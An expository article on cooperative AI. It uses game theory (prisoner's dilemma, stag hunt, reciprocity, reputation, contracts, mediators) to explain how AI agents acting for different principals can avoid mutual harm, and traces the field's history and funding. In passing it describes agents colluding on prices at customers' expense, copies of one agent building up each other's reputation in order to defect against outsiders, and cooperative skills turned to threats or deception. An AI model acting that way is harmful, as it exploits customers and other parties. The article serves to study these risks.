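# Cooperative AI: building cooperation into AI agents and the organisations that develop them

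## What a cooperation problem is, and how cooperative AI became a field

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents, and the people and organisations they act for, can all end up better off when their interests only partly agree. An AI agent here means a program that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, for example by searching, buying or negotiating for someone, whom researchers call its principal. The field took shape around 2020, and most of its theory comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

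Suppose two travel companies each run an agent that looks up fares in the same public database. The database answers quickly while both agents send requests at a moderate rate. If one agent floods it with requests, that agent gets its answers first and the other waits. If both flood it, the database slows down and both companies get worse service than if both agents had kept to a moderate rate, even though each agent did what its company asked.

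Such encounters are still fairly uncommon because most groups of agents at work today belong to a single owner. Much of the field's work is therefore preparation for a time when they are more common. Google DeepMind, in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), expects that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and transact with one another.

### The prisoner's dilemma

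Here, moderate use counts as "cooperating" and flooding counts as "defecting". The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is a *dominant action*, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same holds for B, so if both maximise their own payoff, they defect and get 1 each.

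Mutual defection is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperation alone would get 0 instead of 1. None of the other three cells is an equilibrium, because each contains at least one cooperating agent that could gain 1 by switching to defection. Yet mutual cooperation would give each agent 2. Economists call a change that benefits at least one party and harms none a *Pareto improvement*, and an outcome is on the *Pareto frontier* when no such change is possible. Mutual defection, where self-interest leads the two agents, is the only one of the four cells off the frontier.

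This result depends mainly on the order of the payoffs, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by defecting alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. A *social dilemma* is any game in which each party does better by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### Games that look similar

In a *zero-sum game*, one party's gain is always the other's equal loss. Two agents dividing ten minutes of reserved server time play such a game, because every extra minute for A is a minute less for B. No division is better for both than any other, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 4, 3 or 2 depending on what the agents do, so the agents have a shared interest in a larger total but conflicting interests in who gets what. Games that combine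 shared and conflicting interests are called *mixed-motive games*.

Pure conflict is rarer than the attention it gets would suggest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's programme, considered all games with two players and two actions each. There are 144 such games if only the ranking of outcomes counts, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is also rare in real situations, but offer no measurement of this. They found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) directed around 10 to 15 per cent of their citations of multi-agent work to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They sorted papers by keyword, which is a rough method, but the gap fits AI's best-known successes, which were in games of pure conflict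 such as chess, go, poker and StarCraft.

The preference makes good technical sense because, in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will meet. When the players have interests in common, the designer no longer has this advantage, because how well a strategy does depends heavily on the partner.

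A *pure coordination game* shows this in its simplest form. Two drivers are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right, and they crash if they choose differently. Neither has a reason to cheat; they only need to make the same choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left), then put both in the same traffic scenes. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while versions of the same model without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two agents can each be competent by their own rules and still fail together. It doesn't measure how often this will happen on real roads, because the models belonged to the old GPT-3.5 generation and the researchers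 built in the clash of conventions.

The *stag hunt* sits between coordination and the prisoner's dilemma. Take the first table and lower the payoff of a lone defector from 3 to 1:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two hunters, A and B, can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria in which each hunter settles on one action: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Suppose a hare is worth 1, each hunter's share of a stag is worth 2, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If A believes B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag brings A an average of 2*p*, so A should do it only if *p* is above one half. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, a hare is worth 0, two stag hunters get 1 each and a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, which raises the threshold to about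 55 per cent.

In a stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other party will do, and talking can remove it. If B believes A's announcement that it will hunt stag, B's best reply is to hunt stag too, which gives A a reason to keep its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, announcing an intention to cooperate doesn't help. A benefits from B's cooperation whether or not A intends to cooperate, so B has no reason to believe A, and even if B did, it would do better by defecting. Treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma may therefore lead to penalties where reassurance would be enough, while the opposite mistake leads to relying on promises that will fail because the payoffs reward breaking them.

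### Ability, disposition and rules

People often call an AI system "cooperative" without saying whether they mean what it can do, what it tends to do, or the rules under which it interacts with other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, calls the first "cooperative capabilities" and the second "cooperative propensities" or "dispositions" in its guidance for grant applicants.

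Ability alone does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that understands the game perfectly, predicts its partner without error and communicates fluently still gets a higher payoff by defecting. Such skills help in a stag hunt or a coordination game, where the parties mostly need to understand and believe each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperative abilities can also do harm, because an agent that can bind itself to a fair agreement can use the same means to bind itself to a threat, and one that understands others well can use that understanding to deceive them.

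A disposition to cooperate changes what the agent itself prefers. Suppose A counts each unit that B receives as worth *w* units of its own. If B cooperates, A now values cooperating at 2 + 2*w* and defecting at 3. If B defects, A values cooperating at 3*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*. In both cases A prefers to cooperate if *w* exceeds one half. Such an agent cooperates without outside pressure, but it also keeps cooperating with a partner that exploits it, which leaves its owner with 0. Other dispositions are harder to label as good or bad. The Foundation gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another.

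Rules change the payoffs without changing the agent's preferences. If the database operator fines every flooding agent an amount *f*, defection yields 3 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant action when *f* is above 1. A fine works even on agents that are entirely selfish or whose preferences nobody knows, but someone must be able to observe the flooding and collect the money. Economists call designing such rules mechanism design, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* covers it alongside human institutions such as law and law enforcement. Tewolde's research agenda of September 2026, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, proposes comparing such mechanisms by experiment, because designers need to know which of them support cooperation in practice.

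The distinction matters for interpreting experimental results. An agent that cooperates under a fine of 2 may defect once the fine is removed, so its cooperation under the fine is not evidence of a cooperative disposition. Different parties also control the three levers. A developer trains the agent, while a legislature or marketplace operator usually sets the rules.

### From a workshop paper to a funded field

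Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, prepared *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They defined cooperative AI as AI research aimed at helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They divided the skills and structures for cooperation into four parts and used a small game to show where each is needed.

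*Understanding* means predicting what others will do and knowing what they want. Two researchers who would rather work together may end up on different problems because one does not know that the other strictly prefers a particular topic. *Communication* resolves the stag hunt. *Commitment* becomes necessary when promises are not binding and interests clash. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player could secure cooperation by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. *Institutions* are sets of rules that shape behaviour, from informal norms to courts. They can change the payoffs or link one game to later ones. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 popularised the finding that such repetition can sustain cooperation.

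The authors also had to distinguish cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's preferences match what its human principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperative AI a "horizontal" one, among several principals whose preferences all count. The travel agents show that solving the first problem does not solve the second, since both are perfectly aligned with their owners and still flood the database. The authors concede that a field covering machines, people and organisations may look too broad. They reply that a field is a bet on which conversations will be productive, and that these conversations were not happening.

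In May 2021 four of them, with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, published a commentary in *Nature* for a wider readership. They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to appear as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a 15 million dollar commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit since renamed Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, gave 500,000 dollars to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on game theory for autonomous AI agents.

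*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Foundation's first technical report, shifted attention from the skills agents need to the ways groups of agents fail. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents with the same objective, as with the two driving models. *Conflict* is failure among agents with different objectives. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when pricing programs in a market keep prices high at customers' expense. Seven risk factors, including private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, can cause these failures.

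Their definition of conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. This is broader than everyday usage because it includes two agents that quietly overuse a database. It is also narrower because it excludes outcomes that are unfair but not wasteful, such as the cell in which A takes 3 and B gets 0, which lies on the frontier.

The taxonomy also bears on whether the field is needed, since more capable systems may learn to avoid some failures of cooperation but not others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' objectives. This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma when it is played once, since a more capable player has no less reason to defect.

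By 2026 the Foundation had changed how it described its purpose. In 2021 its mission was to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, it wrote of understanding and controlling "the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", which allows for wanting less cooperation in some places. Larger funders had also entered the field. In June 2026 the Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, offered up to 10 million dollars for research on agents that belong to different principals. That is more than ten times the £657,000 in new grants that the Foundation reported for 2024 in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. The Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers grants of up to 1 million dollars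 each, with decisions due in autumn 2026. The grants are for realistic test environments, studies of how large networks of agents behave, stress tests of the systems that handle identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight.

### Developers as players

Dafoe and colleagues count organisations among the parties that may need to cooperate, and the payoff table also applies to companies that build AI. Here, "cooperate" means holding a new model back for more safety tests, and "defect" means releasing it immediately. If a company that releases alone captures the market, and if rushed releases by both companies leave them with more accidents and no lead, they face the same problem as the travel agents. Whether the real payoffs have that order is an empirical question. If a company would rather wait as long as its rival waits too, it is in a stag hunt, and believable reassurance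 that the rival will wait might be enough to get it to cooperate.

The rules can also hinder cooperation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" together. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, he noted that this could breach antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, unless the US government granted a waiver. A lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. On 29 September six US companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to meet regularly and set safety standards. The Center thinks the accord might serve the same purpose as a waiver.

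## Repeated dealings and reputation

The two travel agents flood the database because nothing that happens today affects how either behaves tomorrow. If they share the database every day, each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. Biologists and economists call this *direct reciprocity*. It requires no fines or goodwill, but the parties must recognise each other, remember what happened and expect to meet again.

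### When the future outweighs one defection

Suppose that after each round the agents meet again with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. Both follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Write T for the lone defector's payoff (3), R for joint cooperation (2) and P for joint defection (1). An agent that keeps cooperating can expect R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiply both sums by 1 − δ, and cooperation is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

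δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used so far, the threshold for δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the agents can expect two rounds, and cooperation and defection each yield a total of 4. At δ = 0.9, they can expect ten rounds, and cooperation yields 20 while defection yields 12.

For repeated dealings to sustain cooperation, the agents must be uncertain when the dealings will end. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. What they do in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent hired for a fixed number of transactions therefore has less reason to cooperate than one hired indefinitely.

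Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because grim trigger is only one of very many equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if δ is high enough and the pattern gives each party a higher average than the party could secure alone, which here is 1. An unfair pattern can meet these conditions. For example, A could cooperate in every round while B defects in every third, so that A averages 4/3 and B averages 7/3, with permanent defection as the penalty for leaving the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

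How cooperation could start among defectors is thus a separate problem. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that reciprocators can gain a foothold if they meet each other often enough. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the newcomers cooperate first, then copy their partner's previous move. Two newcomers earn 20 each, a newcomer earns 9 against a defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. The newcomers do better than the defectors around them if more than one in eleven of their encounters are with other newcomers.

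### Axelrod's tournaments

Theory leaves many strategies to choose from, so Axelrod looked for good ones by experiment. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it repeatedly. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest total won. The winner, Anatol Rapoport's *tit for tat*, cooperated in the first round and then copied its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, where mutual cooperation in every round would have earned 600 and mutual defection 200. The players knew the number of rounds, so strict backward reasoning would have led them all to defect throughout.

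Before the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants what had happened in the first, but not how long the matches would be. The field grew to 63 programs, and tit for tat won again. He credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates immediately, it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does, and other players can easily work out what it is doing. Tit for tat can at best tie with its partner in a match, because it defects only in response to a defection, but it won the tournament by scoring well with many partners.

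Much of tit for tat's success depended on which other programs were entered. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-scored the first tournament (Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol). They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the group winners to a final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, against 30 per cent for the original runner-up. When they matched only the eight programs that never defected first, tit for tat tied for last place. Its original lead had come largely from its scores against two less friendly programs. They also ranked the entries by matches won, which put tit for tat at the bottom, but that objection is weaker, because an owner who wants good service from a database has no reason to care whether the other company gets slightly more.

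The second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so different random numbers could have produced a different winner. The programs were also unusually cooperative, cooperating in 75 per cent of moves, partly because many entrants had designed them with the first tournament's result in mind. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Researchers had trained eleven of the top sixteen programs by automated search. Tit for tat is a sound choice among reciprocators, but the tournaments don't show that it is the best choice in general.

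### What one mistake does

Axelrod's players always made the moves they intended. Real agents sometimes defect by accident, such as when a request times out or a software fault sends a burst of unintended queries. In the table below, both agents have been cooperating until A defects by accident in round 1. Each cell shows the moves of A and B (C for cooperate, D for defect), then their payoffs.

| Round | Both play tit for tat | Both play win-stay, lose-shift |
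|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C: 3, 0 | D, C: 3, 0 |
| 2 | C, D: 0, 3 | D, D: 1, 1 |
| 3 | D, C: 3, 0 | C, C: 2, 2 |
| 4 | C, D: 0, 3 | C, C: 2, 2 |

Under tit for tat, B responds to A's slip by defecting in round 2, just as A returns to cooperation. A then defects in response, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 3 and 0. Each averages 1.5 instead of 2 until another accident interrupts the pattern, and that accident could leave them both defecting instead of restoring cooperation. B would have done better to ignore the first defection.

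*Generous tit for tat* forgives a defection with some probability *q*, so each retaliation in the chain has that chance of not happening. When *q* is 1/3, an average of two retaliations follow the slip before cooperation resumes. But too much generosity can be exploited. A permanent defector gets 3 when its partner forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2*q*, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation only if *q* is under one half.

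*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and changes it after 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. As the table shows, it needs only one round of joint defection to recover. Against a player who always defects, it tries cooperation again every second round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2. Even against itself, it is only just stable with these payoffs. A deliberate defection earns 3 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so any chance that the game ends between those two rounds makes defection more profitable.

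Knight and colleagues tested the original entries with one move in a hundred flipped at random. Overall cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves, and tit for tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They concede that the test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have built in some forgiveness if they had known about the errors.

### Extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a simple strategy can force an unequal split on a partner in this game, which most researchers had assumed for thirty years was impossible. The strategy chooses each move with probabilities that depend only on the last round. A player can set these probabilities to fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does and even if the partner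 has a longer memory.

With the standing payoffs, an extortioner can cooperate with probability 4/5 if its partner cooperated in the last round, and defect if the partner defected. Suppose the partner cooperates in a random fraction *c* of rounds. The partner then averages 1 + 0.6*c* and the extortioner 1 + 1.2*c*, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always twice the partner's. A partner that cares only about its own payoff does best to cooperate fully, which gives it 1.6 and the extortioner 2.2. Press and Dyson simulated partners that improved their own score in small steps, and all of them ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner, though there is no proof that this must always happen. A partner that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. This lowers its own payoff by 0.6 a round and the extortioner's by 1.2, but it works only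 if the extortioner is watching and able to change its strategy.

Extortion does badly once it becomes common. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that a successful strategy spreads and so meets its own kind more often, and that two extortioners hold each other down to the payoff of mutual defection, while two cooperators earn 2 each. In the simulations and analysis in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), evolution favoured generous strategies, which are at the other end of the same mathematical family and forgive defectors. In all but the smallest populations, they could displace any uncooperative member of the family.

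Two exceptions matter for software. Extortion is much more likely to succeed if the two players come from separate populations. For example, sellers' agents might deal only with buyers' agents, so that an extortionate seller never meets another. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also found that such strategies can persist if their users recognise one another, as copies of one program easily could, because they can then exploit others without exploiting each other.

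### Reputation among strangers

Two agents that meet only once have a δ of zero. Cooperating can still benefit them if others learn what they did. In *indirect reciprocity*, C helps A because A helped B.

Suppose everyone cooperates except with partners they know to have defected, and let *q* now be the chance of knowing a partner's record. A cooperator gets 2 each time. A habitual defector gets 3 from a partner who doesn't know its record and 1 from a partner who does, an average of 3 − 2*q*. Defectors therefore average less than cooperators once *q* exceeds 1/2. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who introduced the model in 1998, gave the general condition that *q* must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the one helped. Here the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2. This is the same inequality as for repetition, with *q* in place of δ. Ito and Tanimoto first published a different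 payoff matrix for reputation, then confirmed the match in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (2020).

Nowak and Sigmund gave each player an *image score*, which rises by one each time the player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses. Players help those whose score is positive. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a test by Wedekind and Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students. The students played under pseudonyms and could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. They saw the receiver's earlier choices and knew that the receiver could not repay them directly. According to the review, the results bore out the prediction that those who help will receive help.

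However, if A refuses to help B, a known cheat, A's score drops just as much as if A had cheated an honest partner. C, who sees only the score, may then refuse to help A. A should therefore help B to protect its own record, but if everyone reasons this way, the cheat goes unpunished.

*Standing rules* fix this by taking the recipient into account when judging an act. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let norms compete in a simulated population, and the rule in the right-hand column emerged.

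| What A does | A's image score | A's standing under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a partner in good standing | Rises | Good |
| Refuses a partner in good standing | Falls | Bad |
| Helps a partner in bad standing | Rises | Bad |
| Refuses a partner in bad standing | Falls | Good |

The third row deals with players who help everyone. They leave the burden of punishing cheats to others, and their help lets cheats persist. Stern judging is one of a set of norms called the "leading eight". According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, nearly everyone cooperates once the whole population has adopted any one of them.

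Such rules need much more information. To judge A, an observer must know B's standing, which depends on the standing of those B refused earlier, and so on. If A refuses B, who is a cheat, but C has not heard about the cheating, C will think A turned away a respectable partner and lower A's standing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on whether records should go back this far, and notes that simple rules seem to fit human behaviour better.

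### Copies, new names and perfect logs

Software could supply the missing information. A marketplace can log every transaction, including both parties' standing at the time, and show the log to any agent that asks. That would bring *q* close to 1 and make standing rules practical on a scale that gossip never reached. Some forgiveness would still be necessary because a log does not record intentions, so an agent whose request failed because of a network fault would look like a defector. Agents also may not use a good log well. When Tewolde and colleagues tested language models, cooperation that rested on repetition fell drastically once partners varied.

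New identities are a more serious problem, since a record deters only agents that cannot discard it. Suppose partners trust newcomers and a new identity costs *k*. An agent that defects under a new name each round earns 3 − *k*, while an honest one earns 2, so defecting this way earns more if *k* is below 1. Partners could instead defect against every newcomer until it has cooperated once. The defector then never earns more than 1, but each honest newcomer earns 0 in its first round. Both a high *k* and initial distrust leave honest newcomers worse off, which the marketplace could avoid by tying each agent to an owner who cannot easily change names.

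Copies of an agent can make reputation more informative, but they can also undermine it. If a company runs a thousand copies of one agent, what any copy did is evidence about the others, so a partner can use their record to judge a copy it has never met. But the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the copies are, and the owner can change their instructions overnight. Copies can also build up one another's records. Two that cooperate with each other earn 2 each per round while improving their standing, which they can later use to defect against outsiders. Stern judging would not detect this, because every act between the copies helps a partner in good standing. The marketplace would have to discount dealings between agents with the same owner, which requires knowing who owns each agent.

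## Contracts and mediators

With repetition or reputation, the agents a defector meets later punish it. If the two travel agents share the database only once and nobody keeps a record, they need a mechanism that takes effect during that encounter. They can sign a contract that an outsider enforces, or hand their decisions to a third party.

### A payment for defecting alone

Suppose the two companies agree beforehand that an agent that floods the database alone must pay the other an amount *t*.

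| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by cooperating in both cases if *t* is above 1. At *t* = 1.5, a lone defector and its victim each get 1.5, so neither agent has a reason to defect and the payment is never made.

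A fine paid to the database operator has the same threshold but leaves a lone cooperator with 0. The contract compensates the lone cooperator and keeps the money within the pair. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who impose costs on one another could negotiate the best joint outcome if bargaining were free. Tewolde gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service.

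The agents still have to sign the contract, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject it and defect. If both signatures are necessary and B refuses, A's signature has no effect, so A has nothing to gain by signing.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator needs no payments. It announces its plan in advance, and each agent then chooses whether to act for itself or delegate its move to the mediator. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf. The table shows A's payoff in each case.

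| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for B. If B acts for itself, the mediator defects for A, which gives A the same payoff as defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is better whenever B delegates. It is also better than cooperating directly, whatever B does. An agent that cooperates directly gets 0 against a delegator, because the mediator's choice depends only on who has delegated, not on whether the other agent cooperates.

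Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this theory in a 2009 paper. In their model, agents may delegate to a mediator but remain free to play directly. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all players face the same choices and payoffs, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff with everyone delegating in equilibrium. Much of their work concerned a harder requirement, that no group of agents should gain by leaving together.

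In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can punish a holdout without making the remaining delegator worse off, because defecting is the delegator's best reply anyway. In larger groups, punishment can hurt the delegators. Suppose four agents each hold 1 unit, and every unit contributed to a common pool returns half a unit to each of the four. If all contribute, each gets 2. If one holds out, it gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. A mediator can deter this by withdrawing the other three contributions when one agent holds out, but everyone then gets 1, which is 0.5 less for each delegator than if the three had still contributed. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that never makes a delegating agent worse off. In this example, however, that mediator would keep the three contributing, so an agent would still gain by holding out.

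Ivanov and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they trained a mediator alongside the agents it served, in variants of the prisoner's dilemma and the contribution game. When the mediator was trained only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate to it, in some cases because they did better by exploiting those that did. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added training constraints that made the mediator take account of each agent's incentive to join. The mediator also had more power when agents had to delegate for several steps at a time, since they could not withdraw as soon as a better opportunity arose.

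In another paper, Monderer and Tennenholtz considered an outsider that can promise payments but cannot communicate with the players. According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), they showed that for any equilibrium in which each player settles on one action, suitable promises can make those actions dominant, and the outsider pays only if someone departs from them. In the stag hunt, the outsider could promise 1.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then better whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt stag and the outsider pays nothing. This works only if the hunters believe that the outsider could pay. The result doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because joint cooperation is not an equilibrium there.

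### Why promises may fall short

Coase's reasoning depends on free bargaining, which does not always lead to an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005), players make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions, and then play the game. The outcome can be inefficient even with complete information and no contracting costs.

However, a player can also use its offers to buy an advantage. Suppose the lone defector's payoff were 3.5 instead of 3. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and joint cooperation still yields the largest total, 4. But A could promise B slightly more than 1 for cooperating while A defects. B would then prefer to cooperate, and A would keep almost 2.5. If B has made offers of its own, A can cancel their effect by promising to return the money. B can do all this too. Since they can't both have nearly 2.5 out of a total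 of 4, at least one of them always has a reason to change its offers, so joint cooperation is not stable. With the usual payoff of 3, the same strategy leaves A with slightly less than the 2 it gets from joint cooperation, so cooperation can survive.

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only when both parties accept it. An agent that refuses to sign in the hope of a better deal then loses the other party's promise too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as commitments that each party makes on condition that the other does the same. In its other example, however, sellers promise to match any competitor's price. Cutting prices then no longer wins customers, and charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's dominant strategy.

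### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents that learn from reward make contracts with each other. Before play starts, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions. If any other agent vetoes the rule, they play without a contract. Otherwise, the transfers happen automatically.

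They also proved that if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, total reward is as high as possible in every equilibrium where each agent's plan remains rational at every point in the game. The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them slightly better off than playing without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

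This also explains why the division can be so unequal. In the database game, a veto leaves both agents with 1. A can propose that both cooperate and that B transfer 0.9 to A. B accepts because it gets 1.1 instead of 1, and A gets 2.9. The total is 4, the maximum possible, but A has taken 1.9 of the 2 units gained. Tewolde and colleagues cite the later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), as an example of a design that rules out wasteful outcomes but permits lopsided ones. Letting a second agent make proposals is not a simple fix, because the efficiency result can then fail.

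The experiments covered the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a public goods game, along with simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, in groups of up to eight agents. Christoffersen and colleagues report that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal behaviour once contracts were available. However, as Ivanov and colleagues observe, the researchers fixed in advance which behaviour would trigger a payment, and the agents learned only how much to pay. In a real dispute over a database, deciding what counts as flooding may well be harder than setting the payment. In a later comparison of mechanisms by Tewolde and colleagues, language models drafted whole contracts themselves and cooperated more under contracts than under repetition or reputation.

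A party outside the group could also set the terms. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained such a party, with fairness as one of its aims, to offer every agent the same simple contract. In their simulated social dilemma, this evened out the agents' incomes without lowering overall performance. It solves the problem of the greedy proposer only if the outside party actually aims for fairness.

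### What enforcement needs

In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent cannot break a contract it has accepted, but outside a simulation, contracts need systems to enforce them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, groups these systems by function: some link actions to particular agents and their owners, some shape how agents interact, and some detect and remedy harm.

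The database operator must first know which company sent the flood of requests, and must also be able to tell flooding from moderate use. Suppose that, using its log, the operator correctly identifies a flooding agent with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a moderate one with probability *e*, independently for each agent. Whatever B does, A loses 1 by cooperating instead of defecting, but improves its expected balance of payments by (*d* − *e*)*t*. Cooperating is therefore better for A only if the payment *t* exceeds 1/(*d* − *e*). With *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, *t* must exceed 1.25. If *d* falls to 0.6 and *e* stays the same, *t* must exceed 2. If the operator accuses innocent and guilty agents equally often, no payment is large enough.

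The money must also be available when payment is due. A deposit of at least *t*, paid before play, stops an agent from collecting its payoff of 3 and then avoiding payment by taking a new name. Honest newcomers get the deposit back. Payment also requires that the harm can be priced. Tewolde and colleagues note that transfers often don't work, for example when an item has sentimental value for its owner and is worth less to anyone else.

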